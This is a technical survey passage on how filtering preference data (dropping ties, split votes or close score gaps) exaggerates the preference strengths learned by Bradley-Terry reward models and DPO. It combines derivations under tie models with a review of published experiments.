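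## What preference strength is learned once ties and split votes are gone?

A reward model's loss is lowest when the learned gap between two responses equals the log-odds of the votes in its training data. The bias from a selection rule therefore depends on what the rule does to those votes. Suppose that people vote for A with probability σ(Δ), and that a developer keeps a share k_A of the votes for A and a share k_B of the votes for B. The odds in favor of A in the remaining data are the original odds multiplied by k_A/k_B, so the learned strength is

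Δ + log(k_A / k_B).

If a developer deletes half of the votes at random, k_A = k_B and the second term is zero. The learned preference for the more popular response becomes too strong only if votes for the less popular one are removed at a higher rate. The calculations below assume unlimited data and a network that can fit any pattern of votes. Calculations without a cited source are derived from the definitions of the models and are not published findings.

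### Two models of ties

The effect of dropping ties depends on why people declare them. The Rao-Kupper model, published in 1967, attributes ties to limited perception. As Chen and colleagues explain, Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge whose senses aren't sharp enough can't express a real preference when the difference is small. In this model, each annotator forms an impression of A's advantage, equal to Δ plus logistic noise. The annotator votes for A if the impression is above log θ, votes for B if it is below −log θ, and declares a tie if it lies in between. This gives

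P(A wins) = e^Δ / (e^Δ + θ),

P(B wins) = 1 / (θe^Δ + 1),

and the remaining probability goes to ties. At θ = 1 there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Two equally good responses tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), so θ = 3, the value that Chen and colleagues chose for their own work, means that equal pairs tie half the time.

With θ = 3 and a true strength of 1, A wins 47.5% of the votes, B wins 10.9%, and 41.5% are ties. If annotators had reported every impression, however slight, A would have won 73.1% and B 26.9%. Annotators therefore reported 35% of the impressions that favored A and 59% of those that favored B as ties. People who lean toward the weaker response usually lean only slightly, so a larger share of their impressions falls below the threshold. When a developer drops the ties, A has 81.3% of the remaining votes, and the learned strength is 1.47.

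For any θ, dividing the first probability by the second and taking the logarithm gives a learned strength of

Δ + log((θe^Δ + 1) / (e^Δ + θ)).

For small Δ, the learned strength is the true strength multiplied by 2θ/(θ + 1), which is 1.5 at θ = 3. This multiplier equals one plus the tie rate between equally good responses, so it stays below 2. For large Δ, the gap between learned and true strength levels off at log θ, or 1.10 at θ = 3. Dropping ties therefore exaggerates weak preferences by a larger factor than strong ones.

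This result gives a lower bound on the distortion in a real dataset. Under Rao-Kupper, equal pairs tie more often than any others, so their tie rate is at least as high as the whole dataset's. The same reasoning applies to dropping weakly rated pairs if ratings reflect the size of the annotator's impression, because a rating cutoff then works like a larger θ. A cutoff as strict as Llama 3's would remove about 55% of the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, which implies a multiplier of roughly 1.55 or more for small preference strengths.

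Under Davidson's 1970 model, by contrast, dropping ties causes no bias. The model makes the probabilities of a win for A, a win for B and a tie proportional to e^Δ, 1 and νe^(Δ/2), where ν sets how common ties are. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, note that the model respects Luce's choice axiom, which here means that a tie button takes the same share of votes from A as from B and so leaves the odds between them unchanged. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, write out the consequence that A wins a decisive vote with probability σ(Δ).

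The two models assign different preference strengths to the same votes when some people have no preference. If decisive votes split 81.3% to 18.7%, Davidson's model gives a strength of 1.47, while Rao-Kupper with θ = 3 gives 1. The decisive votes can't show which strength is right, since both models fit them perfectly. The number of ties helps only a little. With ν = 2, so that equal pairs tie half the time in both models, Davidson's model predicts 43.8% ties on this pair and Rao-Kupper predicts 41.5%.

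With predictions this close, even very large datasets may not clearly favor one model. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted both the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models to 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models, of which 20.4% were ties. With one tie parameter for the whole dataset, Rao-Kupper fitted slightly better, with an average loss per vote of 1.0095 against 1.0100 for Davidson, but both predicted ties poorly. Letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs of language models lowered the loss by nearly 0.005, about nine times the difference between Rao-Kupper and Davidson. In a simpler version of this extension, with one tie parameter for each language model, Davidson fitted better than Rao-Kupper.

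*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) found that Davidson's model fitted comparisons of machine-learning algorithms worse than cruder treatments of ties, such as ignoring them. This is weak evidence against Davidson's model. Ameli and colleagues warn that measures of fit aren't comparable between models that predict ties and models that don't, which may affect this result. It therefore remains open whether dropping ties inflates preference strengths, even though the Rao-Kupper model gives an exact size for the inflation.

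### When annotators have to choose

Many datasets have no tie option. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analyzed this case under the Rao-Kupper model. They assumed that annotators who would have declared a tie choose at random, so that half of the ties go to each response. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on these labels learns

Δ + log((2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ))).

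When Δ is positive, the second term is negative, so the model understates the preference by at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)). At θ = 3 and Δ = 1, the votes split 68.3% to 31.7% and the learned strength is 0.77.

This theorem covers data in which every would-be tie became a vote. The conclusion that discarding ties inflates strengths comes from the calculation above, not from this theorem, and the two errors have opposite signs. The table compares the two cases at θ = 3.

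| True strength | Share of ties | Learned if ties are dropped | Learned if annotators flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 48% | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 1.00 | 42% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 2.20 | 21% | 3.04 | 1.79 |

Most real pairs probably fall in the range where these differences matter. Liu, Ge and Zhu cite an analysis of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, in which the preference strength averaged across ten reward models was between −0.6 and 2.94 for 83.6% of the pairs.

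The theorem depends on annotators without a tie option flipping a coin on close pairs. If they follow their slight impressions instead, the votes in the example split 73.1% to 26.9%, and the learned strength is exactly 1. NVIDIA hoped for something like this when it left the tie option out of HelpSteer2-Preference. Discarding the weakest ratings afterward brings back the bias from dropped ties.

Developers can also count each tie as half a win and half a loss, as Chatbot Arena has done. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that this violates Bradley-Terry's statistical assumptions but can work well for estimating competitors' strengths rather than probabilities. Half-wins have the same effect on the average training loss as coin flips, so they lead to the same understatement under Rao-Kupper. The understatement is worse under Davidson's model, where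 coin flips or half-wins cut every strength exactly in half when ν = 2.

### Split votes

When each pair has several votes, a developer can distort the learned preference strength by combining the votes into one label or by discarding pairs on which the votes disagree.

Suppose that n people vote independently and each prefers A with probability p. The probability of a split with a votes for A and b for B is C × p^a × (1 − p)^b, where C counts the possible orders of the votes. For the reverse split, C is the same but the exponents trade places. Dividing one by the other gives

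(p / (1 − p))^(a − b).

When the vote margin is m, the odds that the winner is A are the true odds raised to the power m, so the log-odds are mΔ, where Δ is the true log-odds. The total number of votes doesn't matter, so a 6–3 split indicates the direction of the preference as reliably as a 3–0 split. If a developer keeps only the pairs on which n voters are unanimous, every remaining pair has a margin of n, and the reward model learns n times the true strength.

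In the opening example, 60% of people prefer A and each pair gets three votes. All three votes go to A with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and to B with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. A therefore wins 77.1% of the unanimous pairs, and the learned strength is 1.22 instead of 0.405. The table shows other rules applied to the same 60:40 preference.

| Rule | Pairs kept | Labels for A | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|---|
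| Every vote counts separately | 100% | 60.0% | 0.41 |
| Three votes, majority label | 100% | 64.8% | 0.61 |
| Three votes, unanimous pairs only | 28% | 77.1% | 1.22 |
| Four votes, 2–2 splits dropped, other votes separate | 65% | 65.3% | 0.63 |
| Four votes, 2–2 splits dropped, majority label | 65% | 72.6% | 0.98 |
| Six votes, unanimous pairs only | 5% | 91.9% | 2.43 |

Majority labels raise the strength from 0.41 to 0.61 even when the developer discards no pairs, because they hide the dissenting vote in each 2–1 split. Dropping the split pairs as well doubles the strength. The four-vote rows show that discarding pairs is harmful even without majority labels. A developer who drops only the 2–2 splits and trains on every remaining individual vote still gets 0.63. The last row matches the sign test at the 5% level, which six votes can pass only if they are unanimous. Requiring statistical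 significance from six voters would turn a 60% preference into a 92% one.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) gives a general theory of the effect of majority labels. Like the calculation above, it assumes that labelers vote independently and with the same probabilities. Under that assumption, training on every vote recovers the correct scale, while training on majority labels inflates it in proportion to the square root of the number of labelers once that number is large. Cheng, Asi and Duchi also tested the theory on two real datasets and a partly synthetic one, and the classifiers trained on majority labels were poorly calibrated. Their analysis doesn't cover discarded pairs, for which the inflation grows faster. With nine voters, majority labels multiply a weak preference by about 2.5, while keeping only unanimous pairs multiplies it by nine.

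In HelpSteer2-Preference, unanimity triples the learned preference strength for pairs with three annotators. But the 3–2 splits that NVIDIA reduced to three agreeing ratings have a vote margin of only 1, so on average they provide no more evidence about the preference than a single vote. The exaggeration in the dataset therefore depends on how many of its pairs needed five annotators.

Selection rules can also compound. If annotators may declare ties and a developer keeps only the pairs with three decisive votes for the same response, the odds in the remaining data are the cube of the odds among decisive votes. In the Rao-Kupper example, a true strength of 1 becomes 3 × 1.47 = 4.41. The reward model would predict that 99% of people prefer A, when only 73% of impressions favor it.

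In an earlier example, C was preferred to B with a strength of 0.847, and A was preferred to B with a strength of 0.405. Using majority labels for the comparison of A with B raises its strength to 0.61, which leaves C correctly ahead of A. Requiring three unanimous votes raises it to 1.22, so the reward model ranks A first.

### Score gaps

When a language model judge labels the data, the noise comes from its scores. Suppose that the score gap for a pair equals the true gap plus normal noise with standard deviation s, and that the response with the higher score gets the label "chosen". If the developer keeps only gaps larger than c × s in either direction, the reward model learns

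log(Φ(g/s − c) / Φ(−g/s − c)),

where g is the true gap and Φ is the normal distribution function. This is the same truncation that inflates significant estimates, except that here the reward model sees only the sign of each estimate.

Near g = 0, the slope of this expression is 2φ(c)/Φ(−c) per standard deviation of true gap, where φ is the normal density. The slope is 1.60 without a threshold, 3.05 with a threshold of s and 4.75 with a threshold of 2s, so the two thresholds multiply small strengths by about 1.9 and 3. A pair that the judge would label 60:40 has a learned strength of 0.77 under the first threshold and 1.20 under the second. If the judge scored such pairs repeatedly, 33% of the gaps would pass the first threshold and 5% would pass the second.

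The shape of the noise affects the result, especially when the threshold is strict. With logistic noise, a score threshold is mathematically the same as the Rao-Kupper tie rule, so the multiplier can't reach 2. Thresholds of one and two standard deviations give multipliers of 1.72 and 1.95. Large errors are more common with logistic noise than with normal noise, so more wrong labels survive a strict threshold and limit the learned strength. Developers rarely know which distribution describes a given judge.

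The best-and-worst rule has no fixed threshold, but it also favors responses whose scores contain large errors. Suppose a judge scores eight equally good responses, each with noise of standard deviation s. The highest score averages 1.42 s above the true value and the lowest 1.42 s below it, so noise alone produces an average gap of 2.85 s. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives expected maxima for other numbers of candidates, which imply gaps of 2.06 s for four responses and about 3.5 s for sixteen.

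A developer who uses this gap as a margin in the loss would be training on a difference that doesn't exist. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training ignores the size of the gap, and since every response is equally likely to come out best or worst, the reward model correctly learns that they are equal. The bias appears when one response is slightly better. For small true differences, the learned strength grows by twice the expected maximum for each s of true difference, which is 2.85 with eight responses and would be 1.13 with two randomly chosen ones. Selecting the best and worst of eight therefore multiplies small strengths by about 2.5, and selecting from 32, as Chen and colleagues did with translations, multiplies them by about 3.7.

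A stricter rule is to keep a label only if it agrees with a reward model's ranking. If the ranking of a pair never changes, this rule removes every vote for the lower-ranked response, so k_B is zero and the learned strength has no finite value. Liu and colleagues, the developers of Skywork-Reward-V2, tested their own version of this filter, which uses two reward models. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept, compared with 69% and 72% for filters based on two older models. But people still disagreed with 14% of the labels, which corresponds to a strength of about 1.8 if their judgments resemble fresh votes.

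### Better labels and exaggerated strengths

The labels that remain after filtering are more accurate on average. In the voting example, a single vote matches the more popular answer 60% of the time, a majority label 64.8% and a unanimous label 77.1%. In the Rao-Kupper example, label accuracy is 68.3% when coin flips settle the ties and 81.3% when the developer drops them.

The learned strengths are these percentages expressed as log-odds. If a share q of the remaining labels favor the more popular response, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model learns a preference strength of log(q/(1 − q)). A filter that raises q above the share of people who hold the preference therefore also raises the learned strength above the true one.

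Whether this is a distortion depends on what the labels are supposed to measure. If a question has one right answer and the dissenting votes are mistakes, q estimates the labels' reliability, and the developer may want a stronger preference for the right answer. If the votes reflect different tastes, the reward model will predict more agreement than exists.

### Selection on inputs

If a rule for keeping comparisons doesn't depend on their outcomes, then k_A = k_B for each pair, and a model that can represent the true rewards (a correctly specified model) still learns Δ. This includes rules based on noisy scores, as long as the noise is independent of the votes. If the developer also takes the labels from those scores, the model exaggerates Δ again. Scores from a reward model trained on the same votes cause this problem less visibly, because they partly reflect the random errors in those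 votes.

Selection on inputs still leaves the reward model with few close pairs to train on, and close pairs are the most informative about preference strength. The standard error of the log-odds from N votes is 1/√(Np(1 − p)), so 200 votes give a standard error of 0.144 on a 60:40 pair and 0.236 on a 90:10 pair. Without close pairs, the reward model has to extrapolate from pairs with larger differences. It could then overestimate or underestimate preference strength if the network represents similarity differently from how people judge it.

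Whether a vote ends in a tie may depend partly on the prompt. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three datasets of votes between language models, in which 30–40% of the votes were ties. They had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts of 3,000 comparisons for difficulty and objectivity, and found that ties were 37% more likely for the easiest prompts and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. In 106,000 comparisons, the gap between the two language models' overall ratings had almost no effect on how common ties were, except in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps, where ties were 4% to 11% less common.

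The evidence doesn't establish that people declare ties purely because of the prompt. If they did, dropping ties would only remove easy questions from the dataset, and the remaining strengths would be correct. A strong and a weak language model have different ratings, but both may answer an easy question perfectly. Their responses are then equal, and a tie is the natural verdict under either tie model.

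A vote without a winner can also mean that both answers are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes four voting buttons on Chatbot Arena, including one for a tie and one for "both are bad". Someone who votes "both are bad" may still think one answer is much worse than the other. A developer who merges these votes with ties is therefore dropping some pairs with a wide gap in quality, and neither tie model describes such pairs.

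### If the assumptions fail

Keeping only unanimous votes multiplies the learned preference strength by n only if the annotators vote independently. Suppose that on a random half of the pairs, all three annotators repeat the same person's opinion, and on the other half they vote independently. In the 60:40 example, the probability of a unanimous vote is then 0.408 for A and 0.232 for B. The learned strength is 0.56, less than half the 1.22 for independent voters. Shared errors reduce the exaggeration because they make agreement less informative, but they also reduce label accuracy from 77.1% to 63.8%.

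The calculations also assume that all pairs of a given kind have the same true preference. If half of the pairs the network cannot tell apart have a 90% preference for A and the other half a 30% preference, single votes still average 60% for A. But A wins 68.7% of the three-vote unanimous pairs, which gives a learned strength of 0.79. This is nearly twice the strength corresponding to the 60% average, but well short of three times. A network that could tell the two groups apart would learn three times the true strength for each, so a better reward model can exaggerate preferences more.

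More data doesn't remove the bias. Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable neural network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided that the reward is a smooth enough function of the network's inputs and training ends close to the lowest possible loss. When the data is filtered, the "true" probabilities in this theorem are those of the filtered votes, so the network's predictions approach the exaggerated preference strengths.

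Aggregating votes can work better than training on each one separately when the model makes a wrong assumption about how people vote. Cheng and colleagues find that when labelers' votes don't follow the curve the model assumes and the model trains on each vote separately, adding votes to each example eventually stops improving the estimated direction of the preference. With majority labels, the estimate keeps improving, though slowly. A developer who needs only the direction could therefore reasonably prefer majority labels, and could use them without discarding any pairs.

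For strong preferences, the least realistic assumption is that training runs to convergence. If 90% of people prefer A, then among pairs where all three voters agree, the odds that they chose A are 729 to 1, which corresponds to a preference strength of 6.6. In a sample of 100 such pairs, there is an 87% chance that B never wins. If so, widening the reward gap always lowers the loss, so training doesn't converge to 6.6 or any other value. Cheng and colleagues note the same problem with majority labels, which can separate the two classes so cleanly that no best-fitting model exists. In practice, the learned gap depends on how long the developer trains and on any penalty for large rewards. It may stay well below 6.6, and could end up close to the true value of 2.2 by accident.

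## What have experiments with language models found?

If discarding close comparisons exaggerates preference strength, reward models trained on filtered data should show wider reward gaps than those trained on all the data. Few researchers have checked this. Most who varied the filtering measured how often the trained model ranks two responses correctly, or how often its answers beat another model's. These tests check whether the model gets the direction of preferences right. A few teams also recorded reward gaps or predicted probabilities, and in their experiments the training data affected the strength of the model's predicted preferences far more than their direction.

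### Reward gaps on close pairs

Zhang and colleagues, who classified the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, also trained two Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, one on majority labels and one on every individual vote. All the reward models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. They then measured the average probability that each reward model gave to the response it scored higher, using 500 held-out examples per dataset.

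| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

In log-odds, the MultiPref figures for tied pairs are strengths of about 0.66 and 0.32, so majority labels roughly doubled the strength. That is between the multipliers derived earlier for majority labels, which were 1.5 with three voters and 2.4 with four. In HelpSteer2, the strength increased by about a third. These conversions are rough because the log-odds of an average probability are not the average log-odds.

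For tied pairs, the probability is always for the response that the reward model scores higher, so it can't fall below 0.5, and a reward model with small random errors would give values above 0.5 even if it had no bias. The difference between 0.66 and 0.58 is therefore more informative than the distance of either from 0.5. That difference mostly reflects a change in how Zhang and colleagues aggregated votes into labels, since they did not compare a filtered dataset with an unfiltered one. Training on every vote also gave the reward model several times as many examples.

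Reward models trained on majority labels predicted direction slightly more accurately than those trained on every vote. Measured against all the annotators' votes, their accuracy was 66.3% versus 64.8% on MultiPref and 68.3% versus 67.8% on HelpSteer2. Someone who looked only at accuracy would choose majority labels and not notice that the strengths had changed.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small reward gap could identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, using a score on which guessing gets 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 whichever labels they were trained on, so even those trained on every vote did no better than guessing. Reward models that predict a spread of rewards for each response did better, scoring up to 0.65. The dissenting votes evidently contain some information about which pairs are divisive, but a single reward per response represents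 it poorly. Training on all the votes lowers the predicted strength of preferences in general, but it doesn't lower it most for the pairs that divide annotators most.

Larger reward models gave similar results. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an earlier model in the Skywork series, gave the response it scored higher a probability of 0.84 on MultiPref's undisputed pairs and 0.76 on the tied ones. Language model judges also often pick a winner when annotators disagree. One judge did so on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators, compared with 73.1% of undisputed pairs. A developer who takes labels from such a judge may therefore have no record of the disagreement even before applying a selection rule.

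### Equal datasets with different shares of ties

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) compared tied and untied data more cleanly in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They trained reward models based on two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, on sets of 32,768 pairs each. The share of ties varied from set to set, between 0% and 100%, and a tie counted as half a win for each response.

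This experiment used Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B instead of human voters. It supplied a reference probability for each pair, and the researchers measured how closely the trained models matched these probabilities on held-out data. They used the usual training loss, with the reference probabilities in place of votes. A model that gave every pair a probability of 50% would have a loss of log 2, or 0.69.

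| Share of ties | Llama, loss | Llama, accuracy | Gemma, loss | Gemma, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.04 | 92.2% | 6.48 | 93.6% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 93.4% | 0.60 | 94.7% |
| 50% | 0.42 | 93.4% | 0.58 | 95.3% |
| 75% | 0.53 | 92.7% | 0.61 | 95.2% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 34.3% | 0.69 | 48.1% |

Without ties, both reward models ranked more than 92% of pairs correctly, but their predicted probabilities had a higher loss than a constant prediction of 50%, which has a loss of 0.69. The Gemma model's loss implies an average reward gap of at least 5.8, because the loss on a single pair can exceed 0.69 by at most the size of the gap. A gap of 5.8 corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.7%. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties removed most of the excess loss and changed accuracy by little more than a percentage point.

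Of these results, this one best supports the claim that training only on decisive comparisons makes learned preferences too strong, but it does not establish that restoring the discarded ties gives the correct strength. Counting a tie as half a win for each response pulls their rewards together whether or not the true preference is weak, so ties would shrink an overconfident model's reward gaps in any case. Loss was lowest with 25% ties for Llama and 50% for Gemma, and it rose with larger shares, as one would expect if too many ties made the learned preferences too weak. A developer would need to know the natural share of ties to choose the right mix.

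Another experiment in the same paper suggests that ties aren't necessary if the votes are unfiltered. Liu, Pan and colleagues simulated one vote for each pair, drawn at random according to the reference probability. A Llama reward model trained on these votes had a loss of 0.574, compared with 0.571 when trained on the probabilities themselves. (The reference labels appear to differ between the two experiments, so these losses can't be compared with the ones in the table.) The simulated minority votes were enough to keep the gaps from growing too large. Finer labels helped more with identifying the better response on unfamiliar data, raising accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 76.7% to 81.9%.

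### What ties do to DPO

Chen and colleagues measured the implicit rewards that DPO learns. They trained one model only on clear pairs, which are the pairs of best and worst translations described earlier. They trained another on the clear pairs plus an equal number of close pairs, each containing the two translations of a sentence with the most similar scores. On new clear pairs, the average reward gap was 8.2 for the first model and 2.4 for the second, with the same β.

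The difference was also large on new close pairs. The average gap was near zero for both models because large gaps in opposite directions canceled out, but the standard deviation of the gaps was 13.2 for the model trained without close pairs and 4.8 for the model trained with them. The model trained only on clear pairs gave most close pairs a probability near 0 or 1, even though the translations were almost equal in quality by construction. When Chen and colleagues replaced the DPO loss with one based on the Rao-Kupper tie model, the standard deviation fell to 1.3.

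The models in these results exaggerate the strength of preferences, though not by the exact amounts derived for filtered votes. The translations were ranked by an automatic quality measure that gives the same answer every time, so there were no minority votes for filtering to remove. The clear pairs alone set no finite target for the reward gap, and its size depends on how long the model is trained and how it generalizes. Adding close pairs also doubled the training set.

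Ordinary DPO produced worse translations when its training data also included close pairs. This happened at nearly every value of β that Chen and colleagues tried, and also with summaries of Reddit posts, which they scored by how often a reward model preferred them to human-written ones. Including close pairs also kept DPO closer to the starting model, which makes sense because training on two equally preferred responses should not change their relative probabilities.

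The losses based on tie models avoided the trade-off. With either the Rao-Kupper or the Davidson model, language models trained on clear and close pairs performed about as well as those trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and they moved less far from the starting model. In the 2025 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also report improvements over DPO in mathematical reasoning. The much wider gaps that ordinary DPO learned from clear pairs therefore do not seem to have helped on these tasks. However, the same measure of translation quality was used to select the pairs and score the results, which may have favored the most extreme pairs.

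Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, tested a similar loss on general conversation. They drew sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scores the responses, and varied the share of tied pairs from 0% to 30%. The popular version of UltraFeedback labels one response as chosen even when both have the same score. In one of their examples, two nearly identical answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois both score 8.5, and ordinary DPO would learn to prefer one of them.

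Their loss ranked responses more accurately than DPO, both on 1,500 held-out pairs and on RewardBench. But the held-out pairs contained no ties, and the researchers counted a prediction as correct if the right winner was the most probable outcome. At their tie parameter, equivalent to θ = 1.65, a tie is never the most probable outcome, so the held-out test only checks which response has the higher reward. It can't show whether the loss makes strengths more accurate.

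### Changing the loss instead of the data

Meta's work on Llama 2 is an early example of adjusting preference strength without discarding pairs. Its developers compared reward models trained with and without a margin for strong ratings, which pushes the scores in strongly rated pairs further apart than the votes require. The margin raised accuracy on pairs rated "significantly better" by one to two percentage points and made little difference on the closest pairs. It also split the reward scores into two clusters, more visibly when the margin was larger. A margin can therefore widen gaps even in an unfiltered dataset.

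Liu, Ge and Zhu tried to use the loss to correct the understatement that their theorem predicts when annotators have no tie option. To check the theorem, they simulated a known reward function, generated labels with the Rao-Kupper model and trained two reward models, one with the tie model's loss and the other with the Bradley-Terry loss. As the theorem predicts, the tie model's strengths were closer to the truth. Its error was smaller by an average of 0.021 at θ = 2 and 0.035 at θ = 10. But they report only the difference between the two models' errors, which gives little information about the size of the bias.

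They then added a correction to DPO and trained on HH-RLHF, which has no ties. With Pythia-160M, a very small language model, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 53.3% without the correction to 60.4% at θ = 5. Random guessing would get 50%, so the uncorrected model had barely learned the task. They also trained a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, with θ = 5 only. Its responses beat ordinary DPO's in 55.8% of decided comparisons according to one language model judge and 53.7% according to another.

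These gains are weak evidence that the correction fixed the strengths. Once training has converged, a correction that only stretches or compresses reward gaps doesn't change which response in a pair has the higher reward. The higher accuracy therefore probably came from the correction's effect on a single pass through the data. The published algorithm also seems to adjust strengths in the wrong direction. It assumes that the current gap is too small, calculates a larger one and uses that in the loss. But training moves the gap used in the loss toward the log-odds of the labels, which are 0.77 in the earlier example with θ = 3 and a true strength of 1. The enlarged gap would settle at 0.77 and the reward model's actual gap at 0.58, which is further from 1 than the 0.77 it would reach without the correction. This result is derived from the published steps, and the researchers' code may differ.

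In a last experiment, Liu, Ge and Zhu used two language models to identify ties in HH-RLHF. The first labelled 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and the second labelled 3,553. A tie-aware loss did better as the share of ties in the training set grew, but the fourfold difference between the counts shows that these labels depend heavily on which model is the judge. The researchers name the lack of real ties labelled by people as their main limitation.

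### Are close pairs harmful or useful?

Results on close pairs conflict more clearly when researchers sort the data by score gap. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two responses' scores and trained a language model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The pairs with large differences gave the highest win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and those with small differences gave the lowest. In this benchmark, a language model judge compares answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model.

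Pang and colleagues also recorded reward gaps during training and found that they were widest for pairs with large score differences. These wide gaps could reflect either exaggeration or accurate learning, because those pairs probably have stronger true preferences too. A test of exaggeration would need to compare the gaps with how often people prefer each response.

For the closest pairs, Pang and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the chosen response, rather than dropping the pairs. When they did this for about 10% of the pairs, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, but results on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, got worse. When they did it for about half, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell to 3.8%. Imitation doesn't compare the two responses, so it avoids inflating the gap between them, but the model also learns nothing about how strongly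 one is preferred.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, partly with the same dataset. They used an existing DPO-trained model to calculate the implicit reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. Reward models trained on these pairs were more accurate on RewardBench than ones trained on a random 10%, by 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points across four datasets. In one of the four cases, the reward model trained on the selected pairs also beat the one trained on the full dataset. Models trained with DPO on the selected pairs had length-adjusted win rates about one point higher than those trained on random pairs.

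The conflict may arise partly because the two papers define "small gap" differently. Pang and colleagues measured the difference between a judge's scores, and the chosen response always had the higher score. Qi and colleagues subtracted the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's and sorted by the signed value. The smallest values therefore include negative ones, where the existing model scored the rejected response higher. If more than 10% of all pairs had negative values, every selected pair would have a negative value.

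This method does nearly the opposite of the agreement filter in Skywork-Reward-V2, which should inflate preference strengths. It keeps the labels with the most negative gaps, which favors votes for the response that the existing model ranks lower. By the formula for selective deletion, this should understate preferences or even reverse them. Both teams report improvements, but neither tested whether the resulting strengths were right. The evidence for the Skywork filter, people's agreement with the labels it kept, also concerns the direction of preferences.

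Qi and colleagues justify their choice with the size of the DPO update. For each pair, the update is proportional to σ(−Δ), where Δ is the current reward gap, so a close pair causes a larger change than one that the model already ranks confidently. This is correct when the gap comes from the model being trained, but Qi and colleagues measured it with a different model. At the start of DPO, the model being trained is identical to its reference, so all its gaps are zero and every pair has the same weight, whatever its gap in the other model.

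### A sweep of score thresholds

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, found that changing the filtering threshold made almost no difference to win rates. They studied Direct Nash Optimization, which repeatedly samples responses from a language model, has a judge rate them and trains with the DPO loss on pairs whose ratings are far apart. In theory, the method uses a target probability for each pair, but the practical version treats the better response as certain to win. Its developers keep only pairs with large rating gaps partly to reduce the error from this simplification.

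Tsai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct five times with different minimum gaps on a rating scale from 0 to 6. The win rates are against GPT-4o and adjusted for length. Before training, the model's win rate was 31.7%.

| Minimum gap | Pairs kept | Win rate | Average rating of rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 36.6% | 3.70 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 37.7% | 3.39 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 39.0% | 2.01 |
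| 4 | 13,575 | 37.4% | 1.42 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 38.1% | 0.92 |

The strictest threshold discarded nearly 99% of the pairs that the loosest one kept, but the win rates for the two thresholds differed by only 1.5 percentage points. Under the strict thresholds, the rejected responses were very bad rather than mediocre, and the share of pairs in which the better response came from GPT-4o rose from about 30% to between 35% and 38%.

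The flat result doesn't show that the threshold is harmless. Tsai and colleagues ran each setting once and included no run without a filter, although the method's original developers had found that filtering worked better than using all pairs. The standard error of an unadjusted win rate is up to 1.9 points, not counting variation between training runs. A run with the same minimum gap of 2 in the team's other code reached 43.9%, so details of the setup changed the win rate more than varying the threshold across its whole range did. GPT-4o served as rater, opponent and final judge. Nobody measured whether the reward gaps grew with the threshold. The paper appeared in 2026, but the experiments date from 2024.

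### Why the results conflict

A filter removes some wrong labels, which should help the model rank responses correctly. It also changes the number and kind of pairs left, which can help or hurt. And it removes votes for less popular responses, which makes the learned strengths too large. Most of the experiments combine at least two of these effects.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Equal number of pairs? | What they measured |
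|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Majority labels or every vote | Same pairs, more labels with every vote | Direction and strength |
| Liu, Pan and colleagues | Share of ties | Yes | Direction and strength |
| Chen and colleagues | Close pairs added or not | No | Direction and strength |
| Guo and colleagues | Share of ties and type of loss | Yes | Direction |
| Pang and colleagues | Size of the score difference | Yes | Direction, and gaps during training |
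| Qi and colleagues | Closest 10% or a random 10% | Yes | Direction |
| Tsai and colleagues | Minimum rating gap | No | Direction |

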